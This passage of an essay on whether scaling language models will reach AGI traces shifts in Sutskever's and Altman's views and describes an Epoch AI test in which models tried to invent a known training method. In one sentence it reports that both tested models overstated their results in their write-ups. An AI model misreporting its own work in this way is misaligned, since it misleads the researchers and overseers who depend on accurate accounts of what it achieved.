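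The AAAI panel thought AI systems still lacked some abilities, even with the arrival of reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, its report found that AI systems still struggled with long-term planning, reasoning about causes and dealing with the real world. They also could not learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events. Hassabis had said much of this 17 months earlier. Planning has since improved a great deal, at least in software.

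### Altman and Sutskever change places

In November 2025 Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company, told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was returning to an age of research. He doubted that making everything a hundred times larger would transform what AI could do. He said models did extremely well on tests but generalized much worse than people, and nobody yet knew how to fix this. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but something important would still be missing. He is thus among those who think AGI needs a new idea, yet he expected a system that could learn as well as a person within 5 to 20 years.

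Altman, by contrast, became more confident in scaling. At Cambridge, he had doubted that language models would discover new knowledge by imitating text. He later said at Stanford that the data clearly supported continued scaling, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. An OpenAI model had recently disproved a mathematical conjecture, and he took this as proof that language models could discover new knowledge. He still thought they were much worse than people at very long tasks that require good judgment.

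This change may partly reflect a shift in what he meant by a language model. In 2023 he was talking about systems that mostly imitated text. By the time of the Stanford talk, companies also used the name for models trained with extensive reinforcement learning. He could have been right both times if the breakthrough he wanted in 2023 had arrived by then and he counted it as part of scaling.

If AGI needs another idea, AI might be able to find it, and scaling would then lead to AGI indirectly. Epoch AI tested this on a small scale in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published on 7 October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results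 in their write-ups.

Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it. The test also covered only one method, and AI has made important discoveries in mathematics. One likely reason for the difference is that a program can check a formal proof with little computation, while testing a training method requires training models with it.
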